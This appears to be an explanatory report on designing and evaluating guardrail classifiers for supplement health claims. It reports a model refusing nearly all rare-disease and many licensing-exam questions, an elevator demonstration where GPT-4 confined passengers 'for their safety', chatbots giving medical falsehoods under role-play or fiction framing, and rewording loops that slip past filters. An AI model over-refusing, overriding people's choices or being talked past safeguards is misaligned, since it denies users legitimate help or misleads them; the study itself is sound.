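In *ADAGUARD*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe a classifier from the bank Capital One that takes a list of policies, returns a verdict on each and decides case by case whether to write out its reasoning first. The team labelled training cases as easy or hard by how often three models agreed on the verdict. They then used reinforcement learning to compare the classifier's verdicts with and without reasoning, giving the highest reward when reasoning corrected a wrong verdict and the heaviest penalty when it made a right one wrong.

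On a test set with kinds of policy absent from training, the version built on Google's small Gemma4-E4B model reached an F1 score of 88.2 percent whether it reasoned selectively or about every case, and 86.6 percent when it never reasoned. Selective reasoning cut the average time per case from 11.6 to 7.5 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds for answering directly, but 7.5 seconds is still a long wait in a chat. Near the end of training, reasoning corrected a wrong verdict in about 23 percent of the cases where the model used it, but changed a right verdict to a wrong one in about 17 percent.

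The selective version reached about 90 percent on easy cases but only 63.5 percent on hard ones when scored policy by policy. Supplement claims near the legal line are likely to resemble the hard cases, so a good average score is weak evidence of how the model would handle them. Kazemi Rad and colleagues tested it on users' messages, not on an assistant's replies, and have not fully tested it with poorly written policies. Better training therefore doesn't remove the need for a clearly written policy.

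### The case against detailed rules

One objection to detailed specifications is that they create loopholes. The immune policy applies to replies that mention immunity, infection or an infectious disease. "Give your family a winter without sick days" mentions none of these, so someone reading the policy literally would not apply it, although the sentence plainly promises to prevent illness. Human sellers look for such gaps on purpose. An automated system can also find them, even if nobody intends it to, when it returns each blocked draft for rewording until one passes, because this process selects for wordings that the filter misses.

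Detailed rules can also fail in situations their authors did not foresee, as FDA's test for conditions of natural states did with morning sickness.

In a later article, *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, members of the speed-limit team (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) point out that lawmakers often write rules expecting officials to enforce them with some leniency. A machine that applies such a rule every time is harsher than anyone planned. They argue that whoever automates one stage of enforcement should preserve human judgment at another. For a filter, this could mean that a person reviews doubtful verdicts and complaints.

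Two AI developers have moved away from detailed lists in the documents that guide their models. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the standalone principles in Claude's constitution with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. In October 2026, OpenAI organized its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and respect for human agency, and dropped much of its detailed guidance on style. OpenAI argued that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, but it also kept firm boundaries.

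This is good evidence that the people who know these models best consider lists of rules insufficient. It is weaker evidence about filters, because the two documents serve different purposes. A general assistant meets situations that nobody can list in advance, and often several replies would be acceptable, whereas a guardrail classifier answers one narrow question and the company needs the same answer each time. For supplements, FDA has already settled many of the cases, sometimes in ways that a model could not work out by judgment alone. For example, a label may mention cholesterol levels "already in the normal range" but not "healthy" ones.

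Broad principles also carry risk. In a demonstration by He and colleagues, GPT-4 played an elevator operator bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm. After a passenger told it that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus, a couple asked for the lobby, and it shut the doors and kept them inside for their own safety. The 56 rules in the main experiment came from the kind of list that Anthropic has since replaced, so the high disagreement about them is not evidence against the new constitution. An explanation gives readers more guidance than a bare principle, but it also gives them more considerations, which two readers may weigh differently.

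The immune policy should probably give the reason for the rule but limit when the classifier uses it. The policy could explain that customers who expect protection from a supplement may skip a vaccine or put off seeing a doctor. With that reason, the classifier would catch the promise of a winter without sick days, once the policy's scope also covers promises of staying well. But if it applied the reason to every reply, it might also block "supports the immune system", which the law permits, because some customers take even that as a promise of protection. The policy should therefore put FDA's classifications and the paired examples first, and let the classifier reason from the rule's purpose only where they don't settle the verdict.

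FDA's regulation has a similar structure, with a catch-all criterion after nine specific ones. FDA staff decide what falls under the catch-all. A company can also have a person decide such cases and add the decisions to the policy as new examples. Each example should include a date and a reason, so that someone can remove it if FDA changes its position.

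## How gaps in a specification become over-blocking and under-blocking

If a policy does not mention natural killer cells, the classifier will probably give "maintains natural killer cell function" a middling score. Whether customers see the sentence then depends on a threshold that an engineer may have chosen with quite different texts in mind.

### A thousand borderline replies

In this invented example, a supplement brand's assistant writes 10,000 replies, of which 500 are clear violations, 8,500 are clearly lawful and 1,000 are borderline. A court with the final say would forbid 400 of the borderline replies and permit the other 600. The classifier scores the clear violations near 1 and the clearly lawful replies near 0. Its policy doesn't distinguish between the borderline replies, so it scores each of them 0.4. This is the correct probability that the court would forbid a given borderline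 reply, but it doesn't help identify which 400 it would forbid.

| Threshold | Replies blocked | Over-blocked | Under-blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 0 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 1,500 | 600 | 0 |

Choosing an intermediate threshold does not balance over-blocking against under-blocking. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.41 changes no verdicts, but lowering it to 0.39 reverses a thousand at once. The problem is also hard to see in the overall error rate, because 96 percent of the verdicts at 0.5 are correct even though the classifier catches only 500 of the 900 violations.

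Improving the policy can reduce total errors more than changing the threshold can. Suppose a lawyer adds a few paired examples to the policy, and the classifier now gives half of the borderline replies 0.7 and the other half 0.1, with both scores again matching the true share of violations. A threshold of 0.5 then over-blocks 150 replies and under-blocks 50, for a total of 200 errors, half as many as in the better of the two rows above.

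### The cost of each error

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let *p* be the probability that a reply is a violation, *O* the cost of blocking a lawful reply and *U* the cost of passing an unlawful one. Blocking the reply has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*O*, because it is a mistake only if the reply is lawful. Passing it has an expected cost of *pU*. Blocking is cheaper when *pU* > (1 − *p*)*O*, which rearranges to

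*p* > *O* / (*O* + *U*).

The right-hand side is the threshold. If both errors are equally bad, it is 0.5. If the company considers a miss nine times as bad as a wrongly blocked reply, it is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1.

Passing all thousand borderline replies is as bad as blocking them all when a miss is 1.5 times as bad as a wrongly blocked reply. A manager who considers the two errors equally bad will therefore pass them all, and one who considers a miss twice as bad will block them all. Neither manager has misread the law, and few companies could say with confidence which ratio is correct.

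A third option is to refer the reply to a human reviewer. If referral carries a loss of *r* and the reviewer is always right, it has the lowest expected loss when *p* lies between *r*/*U* and 1 − *r*/*O*. With *O* = 1, *U* = 9 and *r* = 0.2, that range is about 0.02 to 0.8. Reviewing the thousand borderline replies would then carry an expected loss of 200, compared with 600 for blocking them and 3,600 for passing them. The assumption that the reviewer is always right is generous, since competent reviewers also disagree about borderline cases.

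The formula works only if the scores are real probabilities, which a classifier trained on FDA's objections does not produce.

### How false alarms add up

Meeting any one of FDA's ten criteria makes a statement a disease claim, so a team might build one detector for each criterion and block a reply whenever any of them fires. If each detector wrongly fires on 2 percent of lawful replies and their errors are independent, a lawful reply gets past all ten with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. The system would therefore block about 18 percent of lawful replies, or about 1,550 of the 8,500 clearly lawful replies in the example above.

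Real detectors are unlikely to be fully independent. A harmless sentence about vitamin C research that mentions the common cold might set off several at once. The share of lawful replies blocked would be 2 percent if all ten detectors wrongly flagged the same replies, and 20 percent if no two wrongly flagged the same one. If the system runs all ten on each sentence separately, longer replies are more likely to be wrongly blocked. With independent errors, it would block about 64 percent of lawful five-sentence replies.

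The same design does reduce under-blocking. If a disease claim meets two criteria and each detector misses it a fifth of the time, both miss it only 4 percent of the time. So the team shouldn't drop criteria to reduce false alarms. It can instead lower each detector's false-alarm rate to about 0.2 percent, which keeps the total near 2 percent, although stricter detectors will also miss more violations. Or it can use the detectors only to choose replies for a second, closer reading of the whole text.

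### Four causes of a wrong verdict

A wrong verdict can come from the policy text, missing context, the model or the threshold. To find out which, the company can give a lawyer the policy and the exact input the classifier received, and ask which verdict the policy requires.

| Cause | How to recognize it | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy text | The lawyer, following the policy, reaches the same wrong verdict | A policy without an exception for authorized health claims blocks the approved folic acid wording | Add the exception and a pair of examples |
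| Missing context | The lawyer cannot decide without facts that the classifier never received | The product name "Soothing Sleep", without the rest of the label | Supply the facts, or have the classifier return the text as doubtful |
| Model | The lawyer gets the verdict right, but the classifier's score is far off | The policy exempts denials, yet "No, vitamin C will not keep you from catching a cold" scores 0.9 | Retrain or replace the model, or split the rule into simpler questions |
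| Threshold | The score is reasonable, but the cut-off does not reflect the costs | A reply scoring 0.4 passes, although a miss costs nine times as much as a wrong block | Recalculate the threshold, or refer middling scores to a person |

Lowering the threshold to catch one badly specified claim also blocks every lawful text with a similar score. Engineers may still be tempted to start with the threshold because it is the easiest to change.

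Splitting a rule into simpler questions can make a classifier considerably more accurate. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google, applies written rules to images. Given only the text of the British advertising code, the model caught 57.5 percent of the violations. The researchers then had another model break each rule into yes-or-no statements about an image, joined by "and", "or" and "not". Gemma and several vision tools checked the statements, and a program combined the answers. This method caught 69.8 percent of the violations. False alarms fell as well, and the F1 score, which reflects both missed violations and false alarms, rose from 57.1 to 74.9 percent. Some of the gain may come from the vision tools, which detect objects and read text in the image. A company using this method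 should also test the combined result, because statements joined by "or" accumulate false alarms, as FDA's ten criteria do.

### When a more detailed policy helps

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether more policy text reduces errors. It used 4,000 posts from Bluesky, a social network whose posts and moderation labels are public. The posts came in four equal groups: random posts, posts that Bluesky had labeled as harmful, unlabeled posts that closely resembled the labeled ones, and posts from verified organizations. Two of the researchers judged every post under Bluesky's policy, and a third settled their disagreements. They found only 2.7 percent of the random posts harmful.

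The researchers then gave the same posts to a range of models with different versions of the policy. The shortest version had 242 words and only described each category, such as "threat" or "graphic media". Other versions added the reasons behind the policy, detailed rules with exceptions, or both. The models flagged the largest share of randomly selected posts when they had only the category descriptions, far more than the human reviewers did. Detailed rules roughly halved the flagging rate and raised F1 by up to 25 percent. Adding the reasons to the detailed rules increased flagging slightly, which is consistent with the models' tendency toward broad readings.

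With the full policy, Google's Gemini 3.5 performed best on the random posts, with an F1 score of 0.60. It found 67 percent of the harmful posts, but almost half of the posts it flagged were acceptable. Bluesky's own system made no false alarms on these posts but found only 12 percent of the harmful ones. The random posts included fewer than thirty harmful ones, so small differences between models mean little, but the effect of the detailed rules appeared in every model.

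Past decisions worked about as well as written rules for the best models, but required much more computation. Over-flagging increased when Majumdar and colleagues showed the models the past violations most similar to the post under review. This may be because all the close examples were violations, while the safe examples came from organizations' accounts and probably looked quite different from the post. If so, paired examples should reduce the problem.

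Better instructions helped less with a model already trained on other rules. Llama Guard 4, a guardrail classifier that Meta trained on a fixed list of harms, flagged 15 percent of the organizations' posts, none of which the researchers considered harmful. With Bluesky's full policy in its instructions, it still flagged 4.5 percent, more than twice as many as the general model on which Meta based it. Under the same policy, it found about half of the harmful posts that Bluesky had missed, while the general model found 93 percent. Llama Guard 4 made more of both kinds of error than the general model, so it should be replaced.

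### When the missing piece is context

Added text helped less reliably in an audit of other systems. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) examined reclaimed slurs, which are insults from outsiders but which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection. At least five people from the relevant community judged each of 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs. Four general models and four moderation systems then classified the posts as reclaimed or derogatory, with Perspective API, an older moderation tool, for comparison.

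No system agreed well with the community. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 for the three slurs combined. WildGuard, one of the systems, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. Its developers built it to check requests to chatbots, so social media posts were an unfair test, but a platform that installed it would get the same result.

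Where a system accepted written instructions, the researchers added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. This improved F1 for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and two of the moderation systems, but lowered it for two other general models. For ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64 when the researchers added a sentence stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. This gain was partly misleading, because the model's average score fell for both kinds of post, by 0.13 for reclaimed ones and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang conclude that the model hadn't become better at telling them apart. The larger drop for reclaimed posts suggests that it may have improved slightly, but much of the effect resembles raising the threshold for flagging a post, which also lets more real insults through.

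The two studies' results probably differ because the models were missing different information. Bluesky's detailed rules specified where each category ends, and a model could apply them to the post it was given. Whether a slur is friendly depends on who is speaking, which a definition doesn't supply. The community members had judged the posts assuming that the author belonged to the group, which a post alone may not reveal. A supplement filter has the same problem with "It supports your immune system" if it cannot see that the customer asked about flu.

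### Lawful health content that filters block

Filters on general assistants sometimes block ordinary medical questions. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on eight sets of medical questions in July. It refused 17.4 percent of the questions in a set modeled on the US medical licensing exam, and 1,115 of 1,122 questions about diagnosing rare diseases. Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused none of the rare-disease questions and at most 0.4 percent of the exam questions. Difficulty does not explain the difference, because the other three models all correctly answered 83 percent of the exam questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong. With more neutral wording, Fable 5 answered only 9.3 percent of the rare-disease questions it had refused.

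Okonkwo and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's biology classifier had caused the refusals, because the questions looked nothing like the dangerous research it was meant to stop. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) indicates that the classifier was the likely cause. The company had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because it considered misuse potentially catastrophic. Under the threshold formula, if a miss is a million times as bad as a refused homework question, the threshold is about one in a million, and very few biology questions will score below that. A vitamin seller has no comparable reason to block so broadly.

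Anthropic addressed the problem mainly by improving the specification. Its staff rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, this cut biology-related fallbacks, in which a less capable model answers instead, by about 85 percent. Anthropic says the new version still generally catches harmful requests, but does not report a miss rate. The new version still blocks professional research in areas such as virology and toxicology.

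Such high refusal rates are unusual. *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical questions in nine languages, found explicit refusal rates between 0 and 0.44 percent for four models from OpenAI and Google. The highest rate for any language was GPT-4o's 2 percent in Zulu. These figures count only refusals that contained no useful information, so they leave out evasive answers. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a set of 610 mental health conversations, 18 of 20 models refused none. Claude Opus 5 refused ten, mostly about psychiatric drugs or patient care, and Fable 5 refused three, all related to neurodegenerative disease. The same model can therefore have a refusal rate of 0.5 percent or 99 percent depending on the questions. A supplement company should measure over-blocking on its own customers' questions rather than rely on a published average.

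Language also affects how models judge lawful claims. In *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?*, Garg and Fetzer (2025) took 1,975 health and nutrition claims that British or EU law authorizes, translated them into other languages, and asked seven models whether the evidence supported each one. The models wrongly rejected about 3 percent of the claims in English, 8 percent in Korean and 11 percent in Persian. The test can't measure under-blocking, because every claim in it was authorized and a model that accepted everything would have scored perfectly. The models are also old by now, but a shop that tests its filter only in English could easily miss this kind of error.

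On advertising platforms, the evidence comes mostly from the people whose content was blocked. The Center for Intimacy Justice, an American advocacy group, surveyed nearly 160 women's health businesses and charities. According to Context's *Google, Meta, others accused of blocking health content*, nearly 70 percent reported that Google had rejected their advertisements, and more than 60 percent that Meta had removed posts. Organizations with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, and some of the rejections may have been correct. Individual cases are more informative. Tech.eu's *Stop censoring our bodies* (2025) reproduces an advertisement for a diagnostic tampon that Meta rejected for "adult nudity and sexual content". A rule about nudity that doesn't mention medical products doesn't settle whether such an advertisement is allowed, and a classifier that reacts to words such as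 "vagina" will wrongly block it.

One mistaken block can also lead to others. Femia (2025), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, points out that Meta can restrict an account's advertising because of violations in its unpaid posts. If Meta mistakes an educational post about abortion for a violation, the organization may be unable to run advertisements that nobody objected to. The threshold formula should count such penalties among the harms of over-blocking, along with the lawful statements that people stop making. More than half of the women's health creators in a survey reported by Tech.eu had begun to censor their own language.

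### Disease claims that filters pass

The same platforms let through many claims that they forbid. The research group Reset Tech searched for ads for 390 health supplements and found more than 350,000 on Facebook and 2,073 on Google from 2023 to 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Bogus health ads surge across Facebook, hitting EU users*. Health authorities had issued warnings about 20 percent of the products, according to the summary in the Social Science Research Council's *Clickbait Cures*. Reset Tech chose the products in advance, so the counts don't show what share of all health advertising breaks the rules.

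Many of these claims were blatant. The Irish Times' *Facebook, Google ‘profited from adverts for illegal medicines’, report claims* (2026) describes 1,221 ads that urged people with type 2 diabetes to stop taking metformin, a standard drug for the disease. One set promised that diabetes would disappear in two days. Meta's policy already forbids claims to "cure, heal or eliminate" incurable diseases such as diabetes, according to The Star's *Facebook has a health scam problem* (2026), so a gap in the policy text cannot explain these misses. Reset Tech called enforcement "inconsistent, retroactive and delayed" and found that accounts often stayed online after publishing such ads. It also accused advertisers of cloaking, which means showing a platform's reviewers a different page from the one users see. Even a perfect policy and model would fail against cloaking, because the classifier receives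 the wrong text.

Indirect claims are more likely than direct ones to expose gaps in a policy. Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) uses an AI system to search for online advertisements that may break its rules, and in 2025 it examined supplements for autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Three of its rulings that year concerned paid Facebook advertisements. In *EllaOla Brands Inc*, a parent of an autistic girl reported "Fewer meltdowns" after giving her a supplement. In *Healthbio Ltd*, a five-star review began with the customer's age and ADHD. The ASA upheld all the complaints in both cases. In *Get Dopa Ltd*, it investigated an advertisement that quoted a customer calling a product "the perfect gift for anyone with ADHD". None of these phrases contains "treat" or "cure", and at least two come from customers, so a policy that covers only what the seller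 says directly could miss them.

Other sellers traded on a drug's reputation. Ingredients Network's *ASA bans UK supplement ads over GLP-1 weight loss claims* describes advertisements on Meta's platforms for "natural GLP-1" and "Faux-Zempic", which allude to a class of prescription drugs and to the brand Ozempic. FDA's sixth criterion covers such allusions, as its "Herbal Prozac" example shows. But a classifier that learned the criterion only from that example, or from a list of drug names, might not recognize a new pun on a drug's name.

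The ASA's rulings are useful as test cases, but American companies shouldn't copy their outcomes. NutraIngredients' *Menopause claims back under the spotlight following ASA review* (2026) reports rulings against three brands whose advertisements promised, among other things, relief from hot flashes. FDA has permitted claims about hot flashes since 2000. A filter trained on the British rulings would over-block these claims in the United States, even if the model worked exactly as trained.

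Chatbots can also produce false claims about disease, especially when the request is indirect. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots in November 2025, sending each one 90 requests for false claims, such as that alkaline diets cure cancer. A third of the requests were direct, a third asked the chatbot to play a character, and a third asked for fiction.

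| Chatbot | Direct (of 30) | In character (of 30) | Fiction (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 0 | 30 | 28 |
| Copilot | 14 | 21 | 25 |
| Meta AI | 14 | 28 | 24 |
| Grok | 19 | 10 | 25 |

The table counts replies that presented the false claim as fact without a correction or disclaimer. A test that used only direct requests would have ranked Gemini with the two safest chatbots. Modi and colleagues infer that Gemini's safeguards responded more to a request's phrasing than to its substance. The chatbots have changed since then, but the same weakness could affect a supplement filter. The filter may block "this product cures arthritis" but allow a story about a grandmother who took the product and threw away her cane.

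Chatbots can give bad answers even to honest questions. In February 2025, researchers asked five chatbots ten questions in each of five categories, including cancer and nutrition, choosing subjects on which misinformation is common. Two experts rated 49.6 percent of the answers as problematic and 19.6 percent as highly problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026). CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes the faults as inaccuracy and incompleteness. An incomplete answer is not necessarily a disease claim, and a false answer may not break any rule about supplements, so a filter for disease claims would be right to pass many of these answers. A company that wants to stop them needs a separate check for accuracy.

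## Judging a classifier when more than one answer is defensible

To count over-blocked and under-blocked replies, a company needs to know the right verdict on each one. Engineers usually treat past human verdicts as correct and measure how often the classifier agrees with them. This works for "cures arthritis" but works badly for "maintains natural killer cell function", which one competent reviewer may block and another allow.

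### How agreement misleads

The usual measure of agreement is the F1 score, with the reviewer's verdicts taken as correct. It combines precision, *P* (the share of the classifier's flags that were right), and recall, *R* (the share of violations it caught), as

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

which is low if either one is low.

Suppose a reviewer has judged 1,000 replies, of which 100 are clear violations, 800 are clearly lawful and 100 are borderline. The reviewer blocked 50 of the borderline replies, chosen more or less arbitrarily. Classifier A gets every clear reply right and allows all the borderline ones. Classifier B has learned to reproduce all 100 borderline verdicts, but it allows 20 clear violations.

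Neither classifier flags anything that the reviewer allowed, so both have a precision of 1. A flags 100 of the 150 replies the reviewer blocked, for an F1 of 0.80, and B flags 130, for an F1 of 0.93. A company that chose by F1 would pick B, even though only B made mistakes that nobody could defend.

### Reddit's two indices

O'Herlihy and Català both work at Reddit, where volunteer moderators enforce each community's own rules alongside the platform's. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026), they ask whether anyone could derive a decision from the written rules and recorded precedents without adding a premise of their own, rather than whether the decision matches the moderator's.

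Each decision falls into one of three levels. At the first, a rule directly authorizes the decision. At the second, the rules are ambiguous but could reasonably support it. At the third, the decision is indefensible. The Defensibility Index is the share of decisions at the first two levels. The Ambiguity Index is the share for which the rules could also support the opposite decision. Under the immune policy described earlier, blocking "cures every infection" would be at the first level, and blocking the mandatory disclaimer would be at the third.

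A language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, assigns the levels. It receives the post, the rules, the precedents and a proposed decision. Before assigning a level, it must write out its reasoning, cite a rule and state whether the opposite decision would also be defensible. This order is meant to keep it from choosing a level first and then finding a rule to justify it.

The study covers more than 193,000 decisions that a model had made on past posts. These are the results for its two main samples:

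| Measure | Random sample (26,902 decisions) | Sample with extra contested cases (19,899) |
|---|---|---|
| F1 against moderators' decisions | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| Defensibility Index | 92.3% | 87.3% |
| Ambiguity Index | 18.3% | 24.9% |
| False negatives that were defensible | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The first two rows measure different things, though O'Herlihy and Català treat the gap between them as their central result. The Defensibility Index includes posts that both the moderator and the classifier left up, while F1 excludes them. Decisions to leave those posts up are usually easy to defend. If 5 percent of posts broke the rules, a classifier that approved everything would have an F1 of zero and a Defensibility Index of about 95 percent or more.

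The last row is better evidence. A false negative here is a post that a moderator removed and the classifier approved. The auditing model found a basis in the rules for about four in five of these approvals. In the contested sample, the classifier and the moderators disagreed 6,760 times, and the auditing model rated 1,311 of the classifier's decisions indefensible. In the other disagreements, either the rules allowed both outcomes or the moderator had applied an unwritten norm. A supplement company that finds its reviewers applying such a norm should add it to the policy or tell them to stop.

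Agreement can also hide errors. In about 6 percent of cases, the classifier and the moderator agreed, but the auditor found no rule to support their answer.

### What more specific rules change

The community r/AskReddit has spent more than a decade refining its rules and keeps them in three versions: bare titles, titles with short descriptions and examples, and a full text with exceptions and worked cases. O'Herlihy and Català had one model audit the same 37,286 decisions under each version.

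With titles alone, the Ambiguity Index was 18.2 percent. It fell to 8.8 percent with the short descriptions and 7.4 percent with the full text. The Defensibility Index rose only slightly, from 97.4 to 98.1 percent. The extra detail therefore mostly ruled out alternatives to decisions that were already defensible, rather than correcting bad ones.

The effect was strongest for removals, where ambiguity fell from 32.0 to 10.2 percent. A removal has to be authorized by a rule, but anything that breaks no rule can be approved. A supplement policy that blocks listed kinds of claim works the same way, so its writers should probably spend most of their effort on the "block" lines. The policy may not need to be very long, since short descriptions and examples accounted for 9.4 of the 10.8 points. But these results come from one community with unusually mature rules, and a vaguer policy might need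 more.

O'Herlihy and Català also propose a gate that automates decisions only in communities with a Defensibility Index of at least 90 percent and an Ambiguity Index of at most 15 percent, and leaves the rest to people. Among 270 communities with at least 25 audited decisions each, the gate would automate 78.6 percent of decisions. They report a 64.9 percent reduction in risk, but also that the rate of indefensible decisions falls from 5.66 to 2.72 percent, a reduction of about 52 percent. Even the smaller figure probably overstates the benefit, because they appear to have chosen the communities and measured the remaining errors on the same decisions. A supplement company could apply such a gate by subject, for instance by automating verdicts on bone claims while people check those on memory.

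### Can a model judge what is defensible?

All these figures depend on the auditing model, and a lenient auditor would raise the Defensibility Index. If the auditor wrongly accepts a share *e* of the indefensible decisions and never rejects a defensible one, the true share of indefensible decisions is the reported share divided by (1 − *e*). The reported share on the random sample was 7.7 percent. If the auditor wrongly accepted half of the indefensible decisions, the true share would be 15.4 percent.

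O'Herlihy and Català offer four checks against the worry that the indices reflect only the auditor's preferences. First, they argue that the auditor's defense of most of the classifier's false negatives is inconsistent with self-agreement. This reasoning is backwards, because an auditor biased toward the classifier would defend them.

In the second check, 121 respondents rated 30 cases, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the auditor's. That is fairly good agreement about which cases are easier to defend. But it is little evidence of whether the auditor is too lenient, because an auditor that rated every case one step too generously would still rank them in the same order.

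The third check, the r/AskReddit experiment, is the most convincing. The same auditor gave different results when only the rule text changed, so it was responding to the rules. It could still have been too generous under all three versions. In the fourth check, the cases the auditor called ambiguous were also the ones where its scores varied most between runs, but both signals come from the same model.

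A separate robustness test gives some reassurance that the auditor does not excuse every decision. The test included 123 decisions that the researchers had reversed, and a system combining the auditor's confidence with a search for the cited rule caught 115 of them. But the system also missed some decisions with false justifications. Each of these stretched a real rule to approve a post that a moderator had removed. A supplement shop would be doing the same if it defended "supports immune health during the cold and flu season" by citing the line that allows general immune claims.

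The auditor was also inconsistent on hard cases. It judged each of 100 contested cases 1,000 times, and for 44 of them it called the same decision indefensible in between 10 and 90 percent of runs. Half of the 100 cases had been chosen for instability. Because the study was retrospective and Reddit enforced none of these decisions, nobody knows how users or moderators would have reacted.

A company can estimate its auditor's leniency by giving the auditor wrong verdicts on texts that experts consider clear and counting how many it accepts as defensible. Until someone has done this, a Defensibility Index is more useful for comparing two versions of a policy than for measuring how often the classifier is right.

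### Finding ambiguity before the classifier runs

The Reddit audit needs a stock of past decisions, which a company with a new policy lacks. He and colleagues' entropy measure avoids this by having several models judge existing conversations. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, go further and generate the test cases as well. Their method, called DELTA, compares several policies on one subject as follows:

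1. A language model receives two of the policies and writes realistic cases that, if possible, comply with one and violate the other.
2. The model invents people with a stake in the subject, in opposed pairs such as an administrator and a student activist, and describes what each one values.
3. A second model plays each person and answers two questions about every policy and case: does the policy permit this, and does it prohibit this?
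4. The program averages the answers into *x*, the estimated probability that a rater would find the case permitted, and scores the disagreement as 4*x*(1 − *x*).

The score is 0 when all raters agree and 1 when they split evenly; a four-to-one split gives 0.64. A policy's ambiguity is its average score over all cases. Asking both questions matters because a policy may not address a case at all. A rater who answers no to both counts as undecided.

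To validate the simulated raters, Dong and colleagues wrote 20 campus speech policies, from precise bans on threats to a statement that the university "affirms its commitment to truth". They had 30 Americans, balanced by party, apply each policy to 20 cases from real controversies. The policy rankings from the simulated and human scores had a correlation of 0.48, which is moderate but much higher than the correlation from asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy is. The result supports the simulated raters but not the generated cases, because the test used real ones.

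A further test used ten policies that sounded vague but produced agreement, along with ten that sounded precise but produced disagreement. DELTA ranked the vague-sounding policies as the least ambiguous, while direct ratings gave nearly the reverse order. Because the researchers designed the test to make direct ratings fail, it shows that precise wording can mislead a model but doesn't measure how often this happens.

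There is some evidence that such scores predict real disputes. Dong and colleagues cite work by Andy Hall and Elliot Paschal, who had a model rate the clarity of prediction-market contracts, which pay out depending on future events. When one contract in a pair later led to a dispute and the other did not, the disputed one could be identified from the ratings about three times in four.

A supplement company could use DELTA to compare two drafts of its policy on immune claims, with simulated raters that include a cautious lawyer, a marketing manager and a pharmacist. The scores are meaningful only for a given set of cases and raters, so a score of 0.3 would not by itself show that a draft is good enough. Nobody has tested the method on health claims, where people may disagree for medical rather than political reasons.

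### An evaluation for supplement claims

These methods find ambiguity, but a company also needs to know how often its classifier is wrong. It can test this with a set of texts in five parts:

| Part | Contents | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal pairs | Two nearly identical texts with opposite, undisputed verdicts | Both verdicts are right |
| Clear replies | A random sample of real replies on which the experts agree | Low over-blocking and low under-blocking, reported separately |
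| Borderline replies | Texts on which experts can defend either verdict | The classifier refers the text, or gives the same verdict on repeated runs and harmless rewordings |
| Missing context | Clear cases from which someone has removed the decisive fact | The classifier returns the text as doubtful |
| Changed policy | The same texts under a stricter or more lenient policy | The verdicts change where they should, and only there |

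Many of the pairs come from FDA's decisions. In its 2002 guide, for example, FDA accepts claims about "mild mood changes" associated with the menstrual cycle but treats "severe depression" associated with it as a disease. Scoring each pair as a unit keeps crude strategies from scoring well. A classifier that blocks everything gets half the individual texts right but none of the pairs, and one that guesses at random gets a quarter of the pairs right. At least some pairs should use wording that appears in neither the policy nor the training data, because otherwise the test may measure only memorization.

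The changed-policy part is included because a classifier may recognize a risky subject without following the rule in force. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found this problem in existing image filters when different policies required different decisions about the same picture.

For the clear replies, the company should not treat a claim as lawful merely because FDA never objected to it, since the agency examines so little of the market. More than one expert has to judge the texts. For *Conflicting Messages on Food and Beverage Packages*, researchers recorded every package claim on 3,491 Brazilian products twice. Agreement was weakest on claims about reducing disease risk, which are close to the subject that matters most here. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.55 to 0.76 for those claims and was at least 0.82 for every other type. Agreement can be much lower on texts chosen for difficulty. Majumdar and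 colleagues had people judge which of two models had made the better decision on posts where the models disagreed, and kappa was only 0.27.

Five readers who know supplement law would be a reasonable panel. Each should independently give a verdict, cite the line of the policy behind it, and say whether a competent colleague could defend the opposite. If all five agree and none thinks the opposite is defensible, the text is clear. If they split, someone should first check for slips and then decide whether the text is borderline or the policy has a gap. The panel should record its first verdicts before any discussion. In *Landscape of Herbal Food Supplements*, two experienced reviewers judged label claims independently and then talked until they agreed. A classifier test built only on such agreed answers would not distinguish compromises from obvious cases.

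Shoppers' answers are useful as a separate score because the FTC asks what consumers understand, but they should not determine what counts as a disease claim. The survey should include a benefit that nothing on the label suggests, because some participants may choose answers indiscriminately. Assadourian and colleagues suspected this when they found that some participants expected an invented supplement to prevent cancer or osteoporosis.

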